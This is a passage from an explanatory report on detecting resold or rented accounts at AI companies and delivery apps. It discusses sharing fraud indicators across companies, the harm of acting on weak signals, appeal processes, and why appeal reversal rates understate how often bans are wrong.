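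**Shared indicators** could make it harder for a dealer to move from one company to another. If several AI companies recognised the same payment card or network, the dealer would have to replace those as well as the accounts. In July 2025 the British government began giving delivery apps the locations of hotels that house asylum seekers, most of whom are not allowed to work, so that the apps could look for signs of account sharing (the Home Office's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working*).

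A hotel's location is a weak signal, since an honest courier may be delivering a meal there. Sharing weak signals can spread one company's mistakes to others. If three AI companies automatically acted on one another's alerts, the 998 honest customers in the earlier example could lose access to all three. Companies should investigate before they share an accusation about a person, say how strong the evidence is, and delete the accusation after a set time. Even then, sharing will not help them detect a new recruit with a clean record and her own payment card.

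Appeals limit the damage when monitoring goes wrong. Uber says that in the United States trained staff review suspected fraud before it acts on an account, and that drivers can ask for another review afterwards. By contrast, the University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* reports that riders in Britain describe being suspended without notice, explanation or any route to appeal. Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers' data rights, reviewed the dismissals of 11 Just Eat riders and found none of the company's allegations adequately substantiated, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Just Eat riders report unsubstantiated dismissals*. Eleven disputed cases cannot show how often the apps are wrong, but they do show that a useful appeal would need to let riders see the evidence and reach a person who can change the decision.

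When an account is blocked as rented and its holder appeals, the reviewer should ask what the account has been doing as well as checking her identity. The real holder can produce a genuine passport, so an identity check alone may return the account to whoever was renting it. A programmer who used the account herself can usually describe her project, but someone who sold her login to a dealer would struggle to explain requests from 200 strangers.

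Appeal results are a poor measure of the error rate. Anthropic reversed about one in nine of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, but users appealed only about 3.5% of all bans. Resellers may not have appealed, and some honest customers may have switched to a competitor instead. A company could get a better estimate by having staff investigate a random sample of suspended accounts, including those whose holders never appealed.
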